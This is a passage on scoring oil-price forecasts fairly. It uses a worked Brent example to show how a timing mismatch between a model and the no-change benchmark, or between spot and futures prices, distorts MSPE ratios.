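When forecasts from this period are scored, the model and the no-change benchmark should use information from the same date. Suppose that Brent averages $100 in November and that a model had predicted $110. If the benchmark is October's average of $124, the model's MSPE ratio for that month is 100 ÷ 576, or 0.17, which looks excellent. If the benchmark is instead the price on 4 November, say $99, its error is only $1 and the ratio rises to 100.

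The same mismatch distorts tests of futures. A price of $92 is 26% below October's spot average but only about 7% below a spot price of $99. For a twelve-month contract, using $99 instead of the average would move the observation from the group of very steep curves, where futures recently had their best record, to a group where they barely beat the no-change forecast for Brent. A fair test takes spot and futures prices from the same day and compares both with the spot price in the month of delivery.
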